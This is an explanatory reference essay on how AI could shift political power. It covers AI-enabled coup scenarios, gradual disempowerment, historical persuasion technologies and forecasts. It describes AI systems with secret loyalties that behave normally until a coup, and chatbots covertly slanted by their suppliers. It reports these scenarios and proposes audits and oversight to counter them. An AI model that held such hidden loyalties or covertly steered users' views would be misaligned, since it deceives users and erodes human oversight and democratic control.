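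Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with Davidson describes three forms such a takeover could take. Plotters could subvert existing armed forces in a military coup, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power. Persuasion matters most for the elected leader, who first has to win office and may need voters or legislators to tolerate each step.

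A secret loyalty would be harder to find than covert persuasion. A chatbot that promotes a policy has to mention it to users, so regular audits might catch it, but a military system with a secret loyalty could behave normally until the day of the coup. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to check how their systems were trained and to share access to powerful ones, so that no single group can use them unobserved.

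The argument depends on AI becoming good enough to replace most of the people a coup needs, and on one group having such AI well before its rivals. If several companies and agencies have similar systems, they can use them to detect and resist a takeover. Wiblin lists automated AI research as a risk factor because a company whose AI improves itself could turn a small lead into a large one before others could react.

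Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose power even if nobody tries to seize it. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does more of this work, a government can raise its revenue from a few AI companies and has less reason to care what citizens want. Companies that keep people in charge may lose to competitors that put AI in charge, so each company can have a good reason to hand over control, even though this leaves everyone with less influence.

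Voters might be able to stop this while they still have the power to do so, for example by taxing AI companies and sharing the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the changes would reinforce each other. Wealthier companies could buy more political influence, and AI systems that produce much of the culture could shape what voters think of the changes. The poor results of the industry's campaign spending in 2026 suggest that money does not yet buy political influence easily.

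Both arguments are predictions about AI systems that could replace people on a large scale. Neither has been tested directly, but there are small precedents. Chinese police agencies hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition, and a campaign that uses AI instead of canvassers no longer has to worry that they will quit in protest. Such changes could last longer than a change in public opinion. People in the British experiments had returned most of the way to their original views after ten months, but a government that has replaced its police with machines does not have to win the officers' cooperation again.

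## What the historical record predicts for AI after 2026

One way to forecast how AI will affect political competition is to look at the effects of earlier persuasion technologies, which serve as a reference class, or set of comparable past cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended this method in the 1970s because people planning a project tend to study its details and ignore how similar projects turned out. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg later applied it to public works, and he and his co-authors found that rail projects had cost about 45% more than planned on average. A city planning a new line can start from that figure and adjust for whatever is unusual about its own.

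The method works less well here. Flyvbjerg's team had 258 transport projects, while there are only about a dozen cases for persuasion technologies, and some of them overlap. Websites, social media and mobile internet spread through many of the same countries within about 20 years, so a pattern that appears in all three could have a single cause. Researchers also tend to study striking cases, so a famous radio priest is more likely to get a careful study than one hardly anyone heard. Finally, a House member who gains from television and a regime that gains from censorship are both incumbents, but the first result is a poor guide to the second.

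### How earlier predictions fared

In 1959 Senator John F. Kennedy wrote in *TV Guide* that youth was an asset on television, but warned that the cost of airtime could leave candidates indebted to large donors. He won the presidency a year later, after televised debates with Richard Nixon. Airtime did favor candidates who could keep paying for it, but some of the best-measured gains from television in the 1960s went to sitting House members, who got much of their airtime free.

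Margolis and Resnick predicted normalization, meaning that the groups that dominated politics offline would also dominate it online. They were mostly right about who would attract readers, although many observers in the 1990s expected cheap websites to help outsiders. China succeeded in controlling the internet, although President Bill Clinton had joked in March 2000 that this was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. His comparison would have been more accurate for Malaysia, where the government had promised not to censor the internet.

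During the Arab uprisings of 2011, many commentators credited social media with weakening dictators. Evgeny Morozov had just argued in *The Net Delusion* that regimes would use the same tools for surveillance and propaganda. Russia fits both views, because VK helped protesters organize in 2011 and came under the control of Kremlin-friendly owners in 2014. Predictions that deepfakes would upend the 2024 elections were much too dramatic.

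Forecasters who reasoned from low entry costs usually overestimated how much a new medium would help outsiders, and those who asked who would control the medium were more accurate. This comparison is rough, because people remember some predictions mainly because they failed.

### The record by technology

| Technology | Entry cost | Control of the channel | Early gainer | Later gainer | Evidence |
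|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing, 1450–1600 | Low for pamphlets | Many rival printers | Catholic Church | Reformers, city councils | Moderate |
| US newspapers, 1869–1928 | Moderate | Many private owners | Neither side | Neither side | Strong |
| German radio, 1929–1938 | High | Government | Weimar government | Nazi regime | Strong |
| US radio, 1930s | High | Private stations | President and an outsider | Unclear | Moderate |
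| US local television, 1950–1970 | High | Private stations | Few | House incumbents | Disputed |
| Russian television, 1999–2001 | High | One independent owner, then the state | Opposition | Ruling regime | Strong for 1999 |
| US direct mail | High without a list | Owners of lists | Conservative groups | Republicans, then both parties | Weak |
| US voter databases | High | Parties | Governing party | Both parties | Weak |
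| Websites | Almost none | Open, ranked by search engines | Minor parties | Large parties, popular sites | Moderate |
| US social media | Almost none | Platform owners | Newcomers | Rich campaigns, famous accounts | Strong on donations only |
| Uncensored mobile internet | Almost none | Nobody | Populist outsiders | Outsiders, until they governed | Strong on approval |
| Chinese mobile internet | Almost none | Government | Ruling regime | Ruling regime | Moderate |

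The pattern that holds best concerns exclusive control. When a government could decide what a medium carried, it gained from the medium or at least kept challengers from gaining. This fits German radio, Russian television after the state-linked takeover of NTV, and the Chinese internet. A simple formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such a record into a starting estimate:

probability = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

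Here n is the number of past cases and s is the number that fit the pattern. If three out of three cases fit, the estimate is 80%. If the three cases have so much in common that they count as only one, the estimate falls to 67%.

Exclusive control has limits even where the pattern holds, as the fall of the Weimar government shows.

The more popular pattern, in which outsiders gain first and stronger rivals catch up, has a weaker record. It fits three of the nine cases without exclusive government control (direct mail, websites and social media), so Laplace's formula gives a 36% chance that the next such case will fit. House incumbents were the first clear winners from local television, and a governing party was the early leader in using voter databases. Mobile internet doesn't fit because its effect on government approval did not fade in its first decade.

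### AI on the four conditions

AI's entry cost is very low and still falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* predicts that campaigns with few resources may therefore be at less of a disadvantage.

Every campaign will be able to afford a chatbot, but more advanced uses, such as large teams of AI agents, may stay too expensive for some. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, expects the cost of running a very large model to fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030, but does not expect suppliers to pass on all the savings. It also says that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process and suppliers charge for) per task as an ordinary chatbot. If prices fell by 90%, an agent's task would cost between half and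 three times as much as a chatbot's task does today.

Control of the channel is divided, because a campaign can run an open-weight model instead of relying on a commercial supplier. The table shows how far open-weight models lag behind the best commercial ones.

| Measure | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
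| Private benchmarks | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Cyber tasks, tested on a June 2026 model | 4–7 | UK AI Security Institute |
| Cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. Nobody has measured how far open-weight models lag behind commercial ones in persuasion. But even a ten-month lag is shorter than the two years between congressional elections, so a campaign whose supplier cut it off could use an open-weight model about as capable as the best commercial model was at the start of the election year.

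Governments can also limit access. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. An opposition party abroad that had built its campaign on one of these models would have suddenly lost access to it. The AI experts and experienced forecasters the institute surveyed gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of a model on safety grounds by 2030.

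Supporting resources, such as an existing audience, favor people who are already well known. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A senator with a million followers will therefore usually have more influence than an unknown rival, even if the senator's chatbot is mediocre and the rival's is excellent.

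Rivals can quickly copy a campaign's use of AI, since anyone can subscribe to the same model on the same day. Democrats needed years to build mailing lists like the Republicans', but an outsider who finds a clever use for chatbots may keep the advantage for only a few weeks. AI therefore resembles websites and social media on three of the conditions, and control is the condition most likely to make its history differ from theirs.

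### Cheap AI and scarce attention

The earlier model of reach and cost can separate the price of AI from the price of attention:

reach = 1 − exp(−b / (a + m))

where b is a candidate's budget per adult, a is the cost of getting one person to talk, and m is the cost of the persuader's side of the conversation. Suppose a House district has 600,000 adults, the incumbent has $2.7 million and the challenger $400,000, and both spend everything on conversations. Chen and colleagues paid about $2.59 for each person who talked when they offered $1, plus five cents for the AI model. A person paid like the elite debaters would cost about $9 per conversation.

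| Situation | Incumbent's reach | Challenger's reach | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human persuaders at $9 | 32.2% | 5.6% | 26.6 |
| AI at 5 cents | 81.8% | 22.3% | 59.5 |
| Free AI | 82.4% | 22.7% | 59.7 |
| AI at 5 cents, attention ten times cheaper | 100.0% | 88.4% | 11.6 |

Replacing human persuaders with AI roughly quadruples the challenger's reach, but the gap between the challenger and the incumbent more than doubles because the incumbent can buy many more conversations. Making the AI free changes almost nothing, and the gap closes only when people's attention costs less to buy.

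In the table, more money always buys more conversations, which is unrealistic. If only 1.2% of voters will ever talk, which is the share who answered the Meta advertisement, both candidates can afford to reach nearly all of them, and the gap in reach disappears along with most of the effect on the election. If 20% of voters were willing to talk, the incumbent would reach all of them at the five-cent price, and the challenger would reach 14% of the electorate.

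AI could become very cheap without changing elections much, unless millions of people began asking their own chatbots how to vote. That change would mainly help the companies that supply the chatbots.

### Where the comparison with older media fails

Printing presses and television stations carry messages that people have to write and deliver. AI can do that work, which removes people who might object to a message or leak it. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues) describes the view that democracy flourished in the twentieth century because its technologies helped spread power across many groups. AI could instead make it easier to run a state from the center. If so, a history drawn mostly from the twentieth century will make AI look safer than it is.

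Unlike older mass media, AI can also respond to each person's objections. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who at first opposed a position supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of human persuaders. If campaigns can get opponents to talk with AI, its effect will be larger than the historical record suggests.

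Distrust could instead lead people to ignore political messages altogether. Only 8% of Californians surveyed in the summer of 2025 were very confident that they could tell real content from fake online (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). So far, though, labeling a message as AI-generated has not reduced its effect.

The largest difference is the supplier's power to shape each reply, because a chatbot can argue differently with every user. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the hidden instruction worked somewhat better when the chatbot supported basic income (0.057 standard deviations) than when it opposed it (0.022), probably because praise was easier to slip into a conversation. A supplier might therefore find it easier to promote a policy it favors than to attack one it dislikes. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect grew over eight weeks, which is reassuring, but people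 may use the same chatbot for years.

### Forecasts for four settings

The probabilities below are this reference's own estimates, made in December 2026. They are based on the historical record and adjusted by judgment, so the ranges are wide. Forecasts marked with an asterisk count only if a suitable study appears by the date given.

| Setting | Outcome to check | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
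| Competitive democracies | FairVote puts the US House incumbency advantage above 3 points in 2028 or 2030 | End of 2030 | 10–20% |
| Competitive democracies | A field or natural experiment finds that AI conversations moved a national general election by at least 1 point | End of 2030 | 10–20% |
| Dominant-party systems with open access to AI | The first natural experiment finds that the governing party lost votes where AI use was higher* | End of 2032 | 50–65% |
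| Dominant-party systems where the government controls AI | The same finding* | End of 2032 | 15–30% |
| Autocracies | The first natural experiment on public chatbots finds more support for the regime or less protest where their use was higher* | End of 2032 | 65–80% |
| Suppliers | Auditors show that a major supplier deliberately tilted its public chatbot toward a candidate or party | End of 2030 | 30–50% |
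| Suppliers | A published study finds that such a tilt moved a national election by at least 1 point | End of 2030 | 2–5% |
| Suppliers | The best open-weight model trails the best commercial one by more than 12 months on Epoch AI's index | End of 2028 | 15–25% |

In competitive democracies, both sides can use the same models and voters already know the main candidates, so most effects should be small or cancel out. The House incumbency advantage was 1.1 points in 2024 and depends heavily on party loyalty, which AI has no obvious way to weaken. The 10% to 20% estimate allows for a change in how voters use chatbots and for a rise in the incumbency advantage unrelated to AI.

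A dominant-party system holds real elections, but the same party keeps winning them. Internet access or 3G reduced the ruling party's vote in Malaysia, South Africa and Malawi, and three out of three would again imply a probability of 80%. The forecast is lower because phones brought people news that the government had kept off television, whereas people mostly use chatbots for things other than news. Studies that find no effect are also less likely to be published. A defeat alone would be weak evidence that AI had an effect. Botswana's governing party lost power in 2024 after 58 years, and voters had many reasons unrelated to AI. The test therefore has to compare places with more and less AI use, as the 3G studies did.

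Persuasion may also matter less in these systems than who gets to vote. *Don't Panic Yet* argues that attention to AI distracts from voter disenfranchisement and attacks on the integrity of elections. AI can contribute to both. Summerfield and colleagues describe EagleAI, a tool that American activists have used to challenge voter registrations in bulk and that at least one county in Georgia approved for maintaining its voter rolls. A ruling party that controls the rolls could do the same without activists.

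In autocracies, the starting estimate is the 67% to 80% range for exclusive control. Open-weight models are a reason to doubt that estimate, because a dissident can run one at home without the censor knowing. But the Beijing students who were given a way around the firewall mostly ignored foreign news, and a private chatbot does not help people find each other for a protest.

If AI progress is rapid, the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts is a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, they expect the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. Those who expected more backsliding pointed to surveillance, censorship and repression. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that experts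 and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on several benchmarks in earlier work, so they may also be giving the rapid scenario too little weight.

The record is thinnest on suppliers. After Grok's "white genocide" episode, it is fairly likely that people will discover another political tilt in a chatbot, but the covert experiment suggests that its effect on votes would be small. Experts disagree about how many suppliers there will be. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, collected forecasts from 362 people, most of them in North America. Of these, 46% expected that only two or three actors would be able to build frontier models by 2035, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens, and few chose the middle. Nearly 70% thought that the leading AI companies would gain more political leverage from AI than any other nonstate group.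 Jackson, in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, argues that AI may concentrate wealth and power until only the appearance of democracy remains.

The election estimates don't apply to a world in which AI can replace most soldiers, police and officials. No technology in the table could replace them, so the historical record gives no useful base rate for that world.

### What would change the forecast, and what governments could do

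The clearest warning would be open-weight models falling further behind proprietary ones, because campaigns and auditors would have fewer alternatives to a handful of companies. It would also be worrying if a longer version of the covert experiment found that effects build up over a year, or that a hidden slant works well when users ask about candidates themselves. Another warning would be chatbots changing their answers about a government soon after it threatened the companies that provide them. Concern should fall if the lag stays below a year, if independent audits find no slant through the 2028 and 2030 elections, and if armies and police forces that adopt AI buy it from several suppliers and let outsiders inspect it. A victory by an outsider who used AI would be weak evidence either way.

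Subsidizing AI for small campaigns would do little because AI already costs close to nothing. Helping these campaigns get voters' attention would do more. For example, an electoral authority could link to every candidate's chatbot on its official voting page, much as Brazil gives both candidates in a runoff equal time on television.

Control of the channel matters most, and governments could regulate it directly. They could require suppliers to offer all candidates the same models at the same speed, publish the instructions their chatbots follow on political subjects, and let outside auditors question those chatbots throughout a campaign. A body not appointed by the governing party should write any test of neutrality.

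Keeping open-weight models available would give campaigns and auditors an alternative to models controlled by companies or governments, but it also creates a security risk. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A government could reasonably restrict a model that makes such attacks much easier. If it does, campaigns and auditors will need guaranteed access to commercial models on equal terms, because they will have lost their main alternative.
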